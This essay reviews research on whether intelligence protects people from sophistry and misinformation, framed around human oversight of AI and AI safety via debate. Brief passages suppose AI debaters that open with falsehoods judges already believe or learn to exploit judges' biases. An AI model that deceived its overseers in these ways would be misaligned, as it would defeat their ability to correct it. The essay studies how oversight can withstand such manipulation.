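# Does higher intelligence protect people from sophistry and manipulation?

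## Intelligence, sophistry and the judge's task

Psychologists who study reasoning and persuasion ask whether higher intelligence protects people from sophistry and manipulation. Since the late 2010s, the question has also mattered to research on the safety of artificial intelligence. Sophistry here means argument built to convince whether or not its conclusion is true. Manipulation is a broader term. Unlike honest persuasion, it works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, as when a fraudster invents a deadline so that the victim has no time to think. Intelligence, or cognitive ability, is the ability to reason, learn and work with complex information, as measured by intelligence tests.

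The question has become practical because some people propose making humans smarter so that they can cope with AI systems cleverer than anyone alive today. Developers already depend on overseers, who judge an AI system's output in order to correct, train or restrain it, but oversight becomes harder once a system can produce arguments that its overseers cannot check. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues for the proposal on the site If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are not yet smart enough that their believing such a system is safe is good evidence that they have made it safe. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who reliably mistook a feeling of insight for knowledge of how to make gold, and suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein might notice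 when they were rationalizing. Advocates mostly want these people to do research rather than serve as judges, but a researcher who reads an AI system's proposed solution is also judging it, so the plan helps with oversight only if smarter judges are harder to mislead.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that more intelligent people are better at checking arguments. To check an argument, a person has to hold several premises in mind, notice when a word changes its meaning halfway through, think of other explanations for the same figures, and perhaps work out a percentage. Intelligence tests measure skills much like these, so people who score higher should find more of the flaws, whichever side the flaws favour.

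The rival hypothesis is that intelligence helps people defend whatever they already believe. The skills that expose a bad argument can also be used to find fault with a good argument when its conclusion is unwelcome, or to repair a bad one when its conclusion is welcome. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people steer their thinking towards a conclusion that they want or that their group holds, and myside bias when people judge evidence and produce arguments in favour of the view they already have. If intelligent people use their ability this way, they will hold false beliefs about as often as anyone else but argue for them better. A manipulator can exploit this by planting a false premise early, so that victims use their own intelligence to build on it and defend it.

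tsvibt (2025), who works on human intelligence amplification and defends it in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, acknowledges this second possibility. He grants that very smart people can talk themselves into falsehoods, but argues that self-deception has limits. People fool themselves much more easily about abstract, distant dangers than about near, concrete ones, and understanding a danger makes it feel near and concrete. A virus is invisible, but anyone who knows how HIV spreads will recoil from a used needle. This is a plausible reason to expect that as people get smarter, their ability to check claims will improve faster than their ability to rationalize. But the argument is informal, and a subtly wrong answer to an unfamiliar technical problem is more like an abstract danger than a used needle.

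Both hypotheses could be true at once, for different topics or even for the same person on the same day. To judge how far each is true, we need to know what each study measured, which was very often something other than intelligence.

### Ability, disposition, knowledge and distrust

Most intelligence tests rest on a distinction between fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems by reasoning, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge of the world that a person has built up. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the two in these terms in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*. They accept broad batteries such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which covers several kinds of task, as measures of general intelligence. Such batteries are usually too long for surveys about misinformation. *False memory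 and COVID-19*, for instance, reports a study that used Wordsum, a ten-item vocabulary test on which people pick the closest match to a given word. Wordsum scores correlate highly with scores on broad intelligence tests, but because vocabulary is learned, Wordsum measures crystallized ability more than fluid ability. Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including proportions and probabilities, is narrower still. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* describes its correlation with intelligence as strong.

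Thinking dispositions are the ways people tend to use the ability they have. The one that appears most often in this literature is cognitive reflection, the tendency to check and override a first, intuitive answer. Researchers measure it with short trick problems. In one, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, the drill costs $300 more than the hammer, and the task is to find the price of the hammer. When Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave this problem to 4,407 people online, 67% answered $30 and 26% gave the correct answer, $15.

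Trick problems like these may measure a disposition to stop and think, or just skill at arithmetic. Meyer and colleagues found that scores on eight of them correlated at 0.75 with scores on an ordinary maths test, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the trick problems better predicted several other things, including whether people rejected paranormal claims and saw through impressive-sounding nonsense. The researchers then told participants which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average rose from 2.7 correct out of eight to 3.9, so some of the mistakes came from not stopping to think. Participants still missed about half the problems, which suggests that many mistakes had another cause.

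Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, pooled many earlier studies and calculated that general intelligence and numerical ability together account for 69% of the differences between people in cognitive reflection. They found no sign of a separate reflection factor. This conflicts less with the results of Meyer and colleagues than it seems to, because Meyer and colleagues compared the trick problems with a maths test, not a full intelligence test, and they acknowledge that their strongest claims rely on statistical corrections for measurement error. A reflection score probably measures mostly ability and some disposition. A finding that reflective people are harder to fool is therefore partly a finding about clever people, but the score alone can't show how large that part is.

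Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, is much less closely related to ability. Researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Schweitzer and colleagues pooled it with a nearly identical trait, typical intellectual engagement, and found a correlation of 0.23 with general intelligence. If intelligence and need for cognition both follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people in the top half for intelligence are also in the top half for need for cognition, compared with 50 by chance, and the other 43 are in the bottom half.

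Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) measured it with 13 statements, including one that people should always consider evidence that goes against their opinions. They cite earlier work that links the disposition to analytic reasoning. The questionnaire measures which standards of thinking people endorse, and people can sincerely endorse standards they don't follow.

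Domain knowledge is what a person knows about the subject in dispute, and researchers usually measure it by a quiz or professional qualifications. Ability helps people acquire it, so the two are correlated across a population, but a brilliant lawyer who has never studied immunology is still a layperson about vaccines. Domain knowledge matters for oversight because the overseer of a very capable system will often know less than the system does. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper that called for experiments on human judges, separates judging ability from knowledge because expertise often fails to carry over between fields, while skill at evaluating arguments might.

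Distrust is easy to mistake for good judgment, and researchers measure it in two ways that do not agree. One is to ask people about their suspicions in a questionnaire, and the other is to show them many claims and count how many they reject. Hubeny and colleagues measured conspiracy mentality by asking 274 Americans how certain they were of statements such as that secret organizations greatly influence political decisions. People with a more conspiratorial outlook accepted more of the false political headlines (a correlation of 0.31) and were more willing to accept headlines in general. Apparently, people can be suspicious of the powerful and still credulous about the news. There is no comparably firm figure for how either kind of distrust relates to intelligence.

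### Discernment and the threshold for accepting claims

Counting rejected claims is a flawed way to measure performance, because a person can avoid every falsehood by believing nothing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, addresses this flaw by splitting performance into two numbers.

Suppose that every claim strikes a person as more or less plausible. True claims feel more plausible on average, but with a good deal of overlap, and the person accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of true claims and that of false ones, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, written c, is where the person has put the cut-off. Zero is the neutral point midway between the two averages; a positive value means a leaning towards rejection. Both come from the share of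 true claims that the person accepts, H (for hits), and the share of false claims that the person accepts, FA (for false alarms):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z turns a proportion into its position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84.

Suppose person A accepts 80 of 100 true claims and 40 of 100 false ones, while person B accepts 60 and 20. On a test made up only of false claims, B would look far better protected, because B accepts half as many. But d′, which measures how well someone tells true from false, is 0.84 − (−0.25) for A and 0.25 − (−0.84) for B, or 1.09 for both. B is simply more sceptical, rejecting 20 more false claims than A but also 20 more true ones. A third person, C, who accepts 80 true claims and 20 false ones, is better than either at telling them apart.

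| Person | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts out of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 140 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 140 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.68 | 0 |

Whether B's caution is a fault depends on the stakes. Someone whose job involves opening email attachments may do well to copy B. For people who want to know what is going on in the world, B's caution is a drawback, and the meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* accordingly treats excessive rejection of true news as an error to measure alongside excessive belief in false news. The participants in Hubeny and colleagues' political study leaned strongly towards B's caution. On average they accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones, with a mean d′ of 0.52 and a mean threshold of 0.38.

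The same method can measure myside bias. Hubeny and colleagues calculated each person's threshold separately for headlines that suited the person's party and headlines that suited the other, then took the difference, which averaged 0.66. This difference is in the same units as the measure of how well participants told true headlines from false, so the two can be compared directly. For these participants, which party a headline helped made more difference than whether it was true.

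If ability improves checking, d′ should rise with ability for both welcome and unwelcome claims. If ability improves defence, the gap between the two thresholds should widen as ability rises. Neither result can be distinguished from general scepticism in a study that reports only how many false claims people believed. Discernment also depends on both the person and the material, so someone who does well on headlines collected from the internet may do badly on falsehoods that an opponent has chosen for their plausibility.

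### What a judge in an AI debate does

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge decides which is right. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the systems to win. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know any of this beforehand, but must follow each reply and decide whether the last one stands. The method depends on the claim that, in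 such a game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

General distrust is of little use to this judge, who has two rival answers to consider, one of them right. Rejecting both does not answer the question, so the judge needs to be able to tell which is more plausible. On the standard model, A and B would each choose correctly about 78 times in 100 when offered pairs of one true and one false claim. A judge can still admit to being unsure. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities instead of bare verdicts, so a confusing debate could end near 50% rather than in a confident mistake.

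In debate, a judge's prior beliefs are a greater danger than credulity. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if one system opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) raises the related worry that advanced systems may learn to exploit such biases. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate would amplify the abilities of a judge above some minimum level and the weaknesses of a judge below it. The paper offers this only as an intuition and leaves open whether people meet that minimum. One remedy that Irving and colleagues consider is to find the better judges and give their verdicts more weight. They cite a 1997 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness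 partly predicted how much people's views of a conclusion biased their rating of the argument.

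## How ability affects who is persuaded: understanding and yielding

Able people may not always be harder to mislead, because an argument cannot convince anyone who fails to follow it. The social psychologist William McGuire built a model of persuasion around this observation in 1968. In his model, people must first attend to a message and understand it, which he called reception, and then accept what they have understood, which he called yielding. Chaiken (1980) noted that much of the research on persuasion had come to share the assumption that any effect a speaker, message or audience has on opinion comes through one of these two steps.

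### Why the most persuadable people may be in the middle

The model fits in one line:

P(influence) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

The probability of yielding applies only to people who have received the message. McGuire expected ability to raise the probability of receiving a message and lower the probability of yielding to it. More intelligent people understand more of what they hear, but they also think of more objections to it.

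The figures in this example and in the table are invented. Suppose that people of low ability have a 0.2 chance of understanding a message, and that those who understand it have a 0.9 chance of accepting it, or yielding. Their overall chance of being persuaded is 0.18. For people of middling ability, chances of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.30, and for people of high ability, chances of 0.9 and 0.25 give about 0.23. People of middling ability are therefore the most likely to be persuaded, and a graph of persuasion against ability is an inverted U. The table repeats the calculation for an easier message and a harder one, with the same chances of yielding.

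| Message | Low ability | Middling ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 1.00 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Moderate | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.23 |
| Difficult | 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.02 | 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 | 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.18 |

Influence rises with ability as long as understanding grows by a larger factor than yielding shrinks. From medium to high ability, yielding falls to about two-fifths of its earlier value, whatever the message. Understanding of the moderate message less than doubles, so influence drops. Understanding of the difficult message more than quadruples, so influence keeps rising, and the most able group becomes the easiest to persuade.

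The row for the difficult message probably overstates how well able people resist a hard argument, because it assumes that they reject it as readily as an easy one. For example, someone might claim that a drug works because patients in one subgroup of a trial recovered faster. A reader who doesn't know what a subgroup analysis is won't follow this argument, but one who has taken a statistics course can follow it and may well be impressed. To see the flaw, a reader has to ask how many subgroups the researchers tried before they found one that improved, and fewer people will think of that than can follow the argument. A complex sophism may therefore work only on people clever enough to understand it. If yielding in the high-ability group rose from 0.25 to 0.5 because readers missed such flaws, influence would be 0.35, which is more than any group shows for the moderate message.

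The able people in the table reject three-quarters of what they understand, but the model does not show whether they are discerning or just sceptical in general. They may also reject messages for reasons unrelated to quality. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) quote the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that people reject an argument that conflicts with their outlook only if they know enough to notice the conflict. A voter who doesn't know which party is behind a tax proposal may be persuaded by an argument for it, while a well-informed supporter of the other party recognizes where the argument comes from and rejects it without necessarily having found anything wrong with it.

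### Rhodes and Wood's meta-analysis

In 1992, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's predictions in *Self-esteem and intelligence affect influenceability*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. McGuire had expected self-esteem to behave much as intelligence does. For self-esteem, they found the inverted U, with people of moderate self-esteem easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem. Rhodes and Wood explained this pattern using the two steps of the model. People with low self-esteem had trouble taking in the message, while people with high self-esteem tended not to yield to it.

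Intelligence gave no such curve. Less intelligent people were simply easier to influence than more intelligent ones.

This is the most direct evidence on whether intelligence makes people harder to persuade, and it favours the protective view. It does not refute McGuire's model, which predicts the same steady decline when a message is simple enough for nearly everyone to understand, as in the top row of the table. Persuasion researchers have good reason to use such messages, since they learn little about persuasion from participants who can't follow the text. A study that compares only two groups would also miss any peak between them. For the moderate message, comparing low with high ability gives 0.18 and 0.23 but misses the peak of 0.30.

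This defence would have worked for almost any result. If researchers can decide afterwards how hard a message was, they can reconcile the model with persuasion that rises with intelligence, falls with it, or peaks in the middle. A real test has to vary the difficulty of the message or measure how much each person understood. It would also have to include messages hard enough that intelligent people begin to struggle, as an overseer of an advanced AI system often may. Rhodes and Wood's finding is better evidence about advertisements and newspaper editorials than about long technical arguments.

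Their result also covers all kinds of influence, including good advice, so it could reflect better checking of claims, better defence of existing beliefs, or both.

### Persuasion without understanding

A more basic problem with McGuire's equation is that it gives someone who understands nothing no chance of being persuaded, yet patients accept treatments every day because of explanations they could not repeat. Chaiken proposed that people often pay little attention to the argument and rely instead on simple rules, such as "experts are usually right". She called this heuristic processing and contrasted it with systematic processing, in which people work through the message's content.

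A low-ability reader may have only a 0.02 chance of being convinced by the content of a difficult sophism, as in the table, but may accept it anyway if it comes from a professor. An authoritative speaker with a complicated, faulty argument can therefore persuade abler people because they follow the argument, and less able people because they trust the speaker's credentials.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a similar idea into the elaboration likelihood model, which they set out in full in 1986. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who do a lot of it take the central route, and their attitude depends on how they judge the arguments. People who do little take the peripheral route and respond to cues such as the speaker's fame or good looks. The route depends on motivation and ability, according to Macmillan's *8.1 Elaboration Likelihood Model*, from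 a psychology textbook.

Ability here includes knowledge of the subject and the time and quiet to think, as well as intelligence. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* gives the example of a canvasser who stops people in the street to argue about a tax on soft drinks. Someone hurrying to work is unlikely to examine the case closely, however intelligent they are. Close examination, known as the central route, does not guarantee fairness either. A keen soda drinker who stops to listen may spend the whole conversation looking for holes, while a fitness enthusiast looks for reasons to agree. Both are thinking hard, but in the model's terms their processing is biased.

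An experiment that Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman published in 1981 shows how the two routes work. College students heard a report proposing that final-year students be required to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. The researchers told some students that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and others that it was ten years away. The report made either strong or weak arguments, and the researchers attributed it either to a high-school class or to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those with nothing at stake responded mainly to who had written the report.

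### People who like to think

Two years later Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris used the same kind of proposal to study need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. They selected students who scored in the top and bottom thirds on a questionnaire about the trait, and had each read either strong or weak arguments for the examination. Students rated the strong arguments about 2.4 standard deviations higher on average, a very large gap for a psychology experiment, and the gap was wider among those with a high need for cognition. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition* reports that strong arguments, compared with weak ones, also improved attitudes toward the proposal more among these students than among those low in the trait.

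Thinking harder makes people more persuadable when the arguments are good and less persuadable when they are bad. This is much closer to discernment than McGuire's model, which has a single probability of yielding regardless of the argument's quality. An overseer seems to need this ability, but it depends on recognizing which arguments are bad, and the way researchers chose the arguments in these experiments guaranteed that participants could.

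Researchers usually wrote a number of arguments, then asked a separate group of students to think about them carefully and write down what came to mind. Arguments that drew mostly favourable thoughts were classed as strong, and those that drew mostly unfavourable thoughts as weak. One strong argument for the examination was that scores on standardized tests had recovered at universities that adopted it. One weak argument was that graduate students had to take such examinations, so undergraduates should too.

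Under this procedure, a strong argument is one that students like when they think about it. If thoughtful students later prefer the strong arguments, that confirms the pretest worked but is little evidence that they can recognize sound reasoning. A sophism good enough to satisfy a careful reader would have been classed as strong, and more thinking would make people more likely to accept it. *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* objects that researchers treated argument quality as a convenient tool and defined it by pretests or their own ad hoc interpretations, without a theory of why some arguments persuade more than others.

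A second criticism is that the strong and weak sets differed in more than the strength of their reasoning. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the earlier studies had mixed argument strength, which is how well an argument supports its claim, with argument valence, which is how attractive the promised outcome is. "The examination will raise your starting salary" promises something attractive whether or not any evidence supports it, while a well-documented finding that examinations please university administrators offers a student very little. If the weak sets were full of promises that nobody wanted, thoughtful students may have rejected them because they saw no benefit to themselves. Noticing this takes some attention, but not the skill needed to catch a fallacy.

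Argumentation scholars have tried to do better by judging the messages against independent standards. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) draws on a scheme that sorts arguments into types and supplies questions for evaluating each. In one type, argument from explanation, A would generally explain B, B is the case, and so A is probably true. For example, someone might argue that a demanding examination would explain why the graduates of a certain university earn so much, and conclude that the examination raises earnings. The evaluator asks whether there is reason to doubt the premise about earnings, and should also ask whether something else explains it better, such as the university admitting only excellent students. With a scheme like this, researchers could assemble arguments that fail the evaluator's questions but still please readers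 in a pretest. A study of sophistry needs such arguments, and the standard experiments on need for cognition did not use them.

The model has also been criticised as too flexible. A speaker's good looks can serve as a cue for people who aren't thinking about the message. In a shampoo advertisement, they can also serve as an argument, because they are evidence of what the product does. They may also make people think more, or put them in a mood that influences what they think. Because one feature can play so many roles, defenders of the model can explain most results after the fact.

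The split between arguments and cues is also questionable because a speaker's expertise is evidence about whether a claim is true, so taking it into account is not necessarily lazy. When a claim is far outside the listener's knowledge, expertise may be the best evidence available, and a highly intelligent listener may be right to give it more weight than an argument they cannot check. Giving weight to expertise helps an overseer less if the only expert on the question is the AI system under examination.

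### Replications

The 1983 experiment's finding about need for cognition was much weaker in a later replication. Many Labs 3, which repeated ten psychology experiments across 20 sites, tested it with 2,365 participants. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. Participants again rated strong arguments above weak ones, but the gap shrank from about 2.4 standard deviations to less than 0.4, and need for cognition had no detectable effect on its size. The researchers still found no effect when they compared only the top and bottom thirds of participants by need for cognition, as the original experiment had.

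Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had flaws. One possible weakness was that the project had used a six-item questionnaire, which measured the trait less reliably than the full version, although the researchers doubted that this alone could have hidden the effect in so large a sample. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu then tested the Many Labs 3 procedure alongside a revised one, and found the original pattern with the revised one.

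Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) retested that result in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, with 1,219 people at nine locations. Using the revised procedure, they also found that people high in need for cognition responded more to argument quality. The effect accounted for about 2.4% of the variation in responses that other factors left unexplained, compared with 17% in 1983. Part of the drop arises because the 1983 study compared only people at the extremes of the trait, which inflates its apparent importance. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one, so it is unclear why Many Labs 3 had found no such effect.

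This effect is modest but not trivial. It means, roughly, that each additional standard deviation of need for cognition widens the gap between people's responses to strong and weak arguments by 0.3 standard deviations. The figure for intelligence could be very different. If intelligence worked only by making people keener to think, each standard deviation of it would widen the gap by only about 0.07 standard deviations, because Schweitzer and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two traits.

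Intelligence presumably also helps people more directly, by letting them see what is wrong with an argument once they start thinking about it. Experiments that sort people by how much they enjoy thinking, including recent ones on persuasion by chatbots, do not measure this effect. Experiments that define a bad argument as one that readers dislike cannot measure it either. Measuring it requires testing participants' ability and using claims that researchers know to be true or false.

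## Ability and telling true claims from false ones

Experiments on false news are the best evidence that ability protects people, and they meet both requirements reasonably well. Researchers take false headlines from fact-checking sites and true ones from established news organizations, then ask people to judge them. Most of the experiments also include a short test of cognitive reflection, which Otero and colleagues found measures mostly intelligence and numerical ability.

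### Lazy or biased

Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased*, argue that people believe invented political stories because they do not stop to think, and that those who do will usually notice that the story is implausible. The rival account is motivated reasoning, in which people who think harder are better at convincing themselves of whatever suits their party. The two accounts differ most on false stories that favour the reader's own side, which more reflective people should believe less often if the problem is laziness and more often if it is rationalization.

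In the first study, in January 2017, 802 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated the accuracy of 30 headlines on a four-point scale. The headlines were laid out like Facebook posts, each with a picture and a source. Half were true, and within each half a third favoured Democrats, a third favoured Republicans and a third were not political. After rating the headlines, participants tried seven trick problems, four of which needed no arithmetic. The second study repeated the procedure with 2,644 Americans and 24 political headlines.

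Reflective people were less likely to believe false headlines, including those that favoured their own side. Among people who preferred Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump, the correlation between reflection and belief in these congenial false headlines was −0.25 in the first study and −0.20 in the second. Among those who preferred Trump, it was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, and then −0.14. Reflective people rated true headlines as slightly more accurate, if anything, so they were not simply rejecting everything. The overall correlation between reflection and discernment was 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second, and it shrank only a little when Pennycook and Rand allowed for age, gender, education and conservatism. It also held in the first study when they dropped every headline that a participant remembered seeing before, so reflective people were not just better at recalling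 the news.

Pennycook and Rand also found that people told true headlines from false ones better when the headlines suited their own side, which they counted as further evidence against motivated reasoning. This second argument is weaker, because someone can be good at telling true from false among headlines that suit their side and still believe too many of them. Participants did rate false headlines as more accurate when they favoured their own side. Pennycook and Rand suggest that supporters of different parties simply start with different beliefs about what is plausible. They may be right, but the discernment scores can't show whether they are.

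### Discernment and caution in the pooled data

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, separated discernment from the acceptance threshold. They collected the raw responses from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments and got about 68% of them right. They fitted a single signal-detection model, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Each row of the table compares people one standard deviation above the average on a trait with people one standard deviation below it. A positive number in the last column means more caution.

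| Factor | Change in discernment (d′) | Change in threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | +0.66 | +0.19 |
| Age | +0.38 | +0.19 |
| Education | +0.07 (not clearly above zero) | −0.10 |
| Headline suits the reader's party | +0.10 (not clearly above zero) | −0.29 |

Of the four factors, reflection had the largest effect on discernment, and it also made people somewhat more cautious. Older people were also more discerning and more cautious, despite their reputation for being easy to fool online. Sultan and colleagues suggest accumulated knowledge as one possible reason, but warn that older people who take part in online studies may be unusually comfortable using the internet.

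More surprisingly, people with more schooling were hardly any better at telling true headlines from false ones, and were slightly more inclined to believe headlines in general. Sultan and colleagues take this as a reason to worry about what schools teach. But their model holds reflection constant, so if schooling makes people more reflective, that benefit would count as an effect of reflection. In both of Pennycook and Rand's studies, education on its own had a small positive correlation (0.13) with discernment. It is safer to conclude that a degree adds little for people who are equally reflective.

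A headline's politics affected how readily people called it true but had no clear effect on how well they told true headlines from false ones. Familiarity had a similar but much stronger effect. In the six experiments that asked about it, people were far more likely to call a headline true, whether or not it was, if they thought they had seen it before. Sultan and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect at different levels of cognitive ability. A manipulator who repeats a claim often enough may therefore persuade people who would have rejected it when it was new.

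### How many fewer falsehoods

In the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, reflection correlated at −0.19 with the share of false headlines that people accepted, a typical correlation for this research. People accepted 28% of false headlines on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Someone one standard deviation above the mean in reflection should therefore accept about 25 false headlines in 100 instead of 28 (0.19 × 15 ≈ 3).

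The coefficients from Sultan and colleagues imply a bigger difference. On their model, an average person accepts about 27 false headlines in 100, and a person one standard deviation higher in reflection accepts about 19. Roughly a third of that drop comes from greater caution and the rest from better discernment. One possible reason for the gap is that Hubeny and colleagues showed headlines as plain text without a source, while Sultan and colleagues found better discernment in experiments that displayed the source. On either estimate, the more reflective person still accepts at least two-thirds as many false headlines as the average person.

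Sultan and colleagues also found that party affected the thresholds of reflective people more than those of others. This wider gap fits the idea that ability helps people defend their beliefs, but the same data also showed the large gain in discernment. The next table combines their coefficients into a rough estimate of the net result. It shows how many headlines in 100 a person would accept at one standard deviation below and above the mean in reflection, when the headlines lean towards the person's own party (welcome) or the other one (unwelcome).

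| Headline | Less reflective person | More reflective person |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome and true | 73 | 80 |
| Welcome but false | 39 | 23 |
| Unwelcome but true | 64 | 66 |
| Unwelcome and false | 33 | 15 |

More reflective people believe far fewer falsehoods, both welcome and unwelcome, which supports Pennycook and Rand. Reflection hardly helps people accept unwelcome truths, however. Better discernment should lead reflective people to accept more of these, but their extra caution towards news from the other side cancels most of the gain.

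The widening gap is the least secure of these findings. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small and some large, representative studies have looked for it without finding it. Hubeny and colleagues also found no robust relation between reflection and either myside bias or the general threshold. They did find that reflection correlated with better discernment, both for political headlines (0.30) and, in a second study, for claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

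### Profound-sounding nonsense

Another line of research uses statements with no political content. Participants read grammatical sentences assembled at random from abstract buzzwords, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", and rate how profound each one is. Because the sentences are meaningless, a high rating suggests that the reader responded to how they sound.

*Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, found that people who scored higher on cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and numerical ability found pseudo-profound nonsense less profound. It covered 46 experiments with more than 13,600 participants, mostly in Canada and the United States, according to Dolan (2025), in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*.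 The correlation was strongest for reflection and somewhat weaker for verbal and arithmetical skill.

In *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found a correlation of −0.28 between IQ and profundity ratings among 672 people. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people in the top half for IQ rate the statements as less profound than the median person does, compared with 50 if IQ and ratings were unrelated.

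Some of this may come from a tendency to rate everything highly rather than from poor judgment. Sepúlveda-Páez and colleagues found that people who find the nonsense profound also tend to find depth in motivational quotations and mundane statements. Hubeny and colleagues used the same kind of nonsense test alongside their headlines, which helps separate the two explanations. People who were more impressed by nonsense were worse at telling true headlines from false (a correlation of −0.25) and had a slightly lower threshold for accepting any headline (−0.14). Being impressed by nonsense therefore seems to reflect both poor discernment and a readiness to accept claims in general, with poor discernment the larger factor.

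### Corrections and false memories

Misinformation often continues to influence people after they read a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024) tested whether ability helps people recover from being misled. Their study is one of the few in this area to test fluid intelligence, which they measured with ten logic puzzles about what follows from a set of premises.

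In two experiments, 355 and 725 participants read about a fictitious Estonian technology company that let its employees choose their own working hours. One group's article added that the scheme had lost the company money because employees were inefficient when they worked late in the evening. This group later read a fact-check, which said that the report was careless and that expired supply contracts had caused the losses. People who did better on the logic puzzles changed their attitude to the scheme more after reading the correction. Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking, made no reliable difference.

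The effect of intelligence was small. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the puzzles shifted about 0.07 points more on a seven-point scale. Hutmacher and colleagues also compared the corrected group with people who had never read the false claim. The claim still had some influence on the corrected group in the first experiment but no detectable influence in the second, and intelligence did not reliably predict how much influence remained in either. They describe an earlier experiment, published in 2017, with a clearer result. Participants read a description of a young woman that included a claim that she stole drugs, and then learned that the claim was untrue. The claim still affected the impressions of people with low vocabulary scores but not those of people with high scores.

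These experiments probably measure how well people understand a new message and combine it with an old one. Participants in the Estonian experiments could not check the article or the fact-check, both of which the researchers had made up. A dishonest correction from an equally convincing website might also have changed the views of the more intelligent participants more than those of the others. Ability helps people update their beliefs, which is an advantage only if the new information is better than the old.

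Research on eyewitnesses concerns memory more than argument. In a typical experiment, people watch a film of an event, read an account of it that changes some details, and then answer questions about what they saw. Someone who watched a thief carry a spanner may read that it was a screwdriver and later remember seeing a screwdriver. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene, 2024) reviewed nine studies of adults, which reported 23 associations between cognitive ability and susceptibility to these false details. For nearly every kind of ability reviewed, including general intelligence, perception and memory, people with higher ability adopted fewer of the false details.

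No ability gave complete protection. Brassil and colleagues mention that even people who can recall their own lives in extraordinary detail pick up false memories in these experiments. It is also unclear how ability helps. More able people may store more of the original scene, notice that the later account contradicts it, or keep better track of where each detail came from. Adults over 65 are more prone to this memory error than younger adults, although older people are better at judging headlines. Resistance to misinformation evidently involves more than one skill, and a person may be strong in one and weak in another.

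### Why headlines are an easy test

False headlines are easier to see through than a skilled manipulator's claims. Each is about a sentence long, which is too short to hide an error in a chain of reasoning. The people who invent them want them to spread, and a story that Hillary Clinton was drunk and got into a scuffle with her own staff on election night spreads because it is outrageous, which also makes it hard to believe. A headline is also the same for every reader, while a skilled manipulator can choose a claim to suit what the victim already knows or fears and adjust it when the victim objects.

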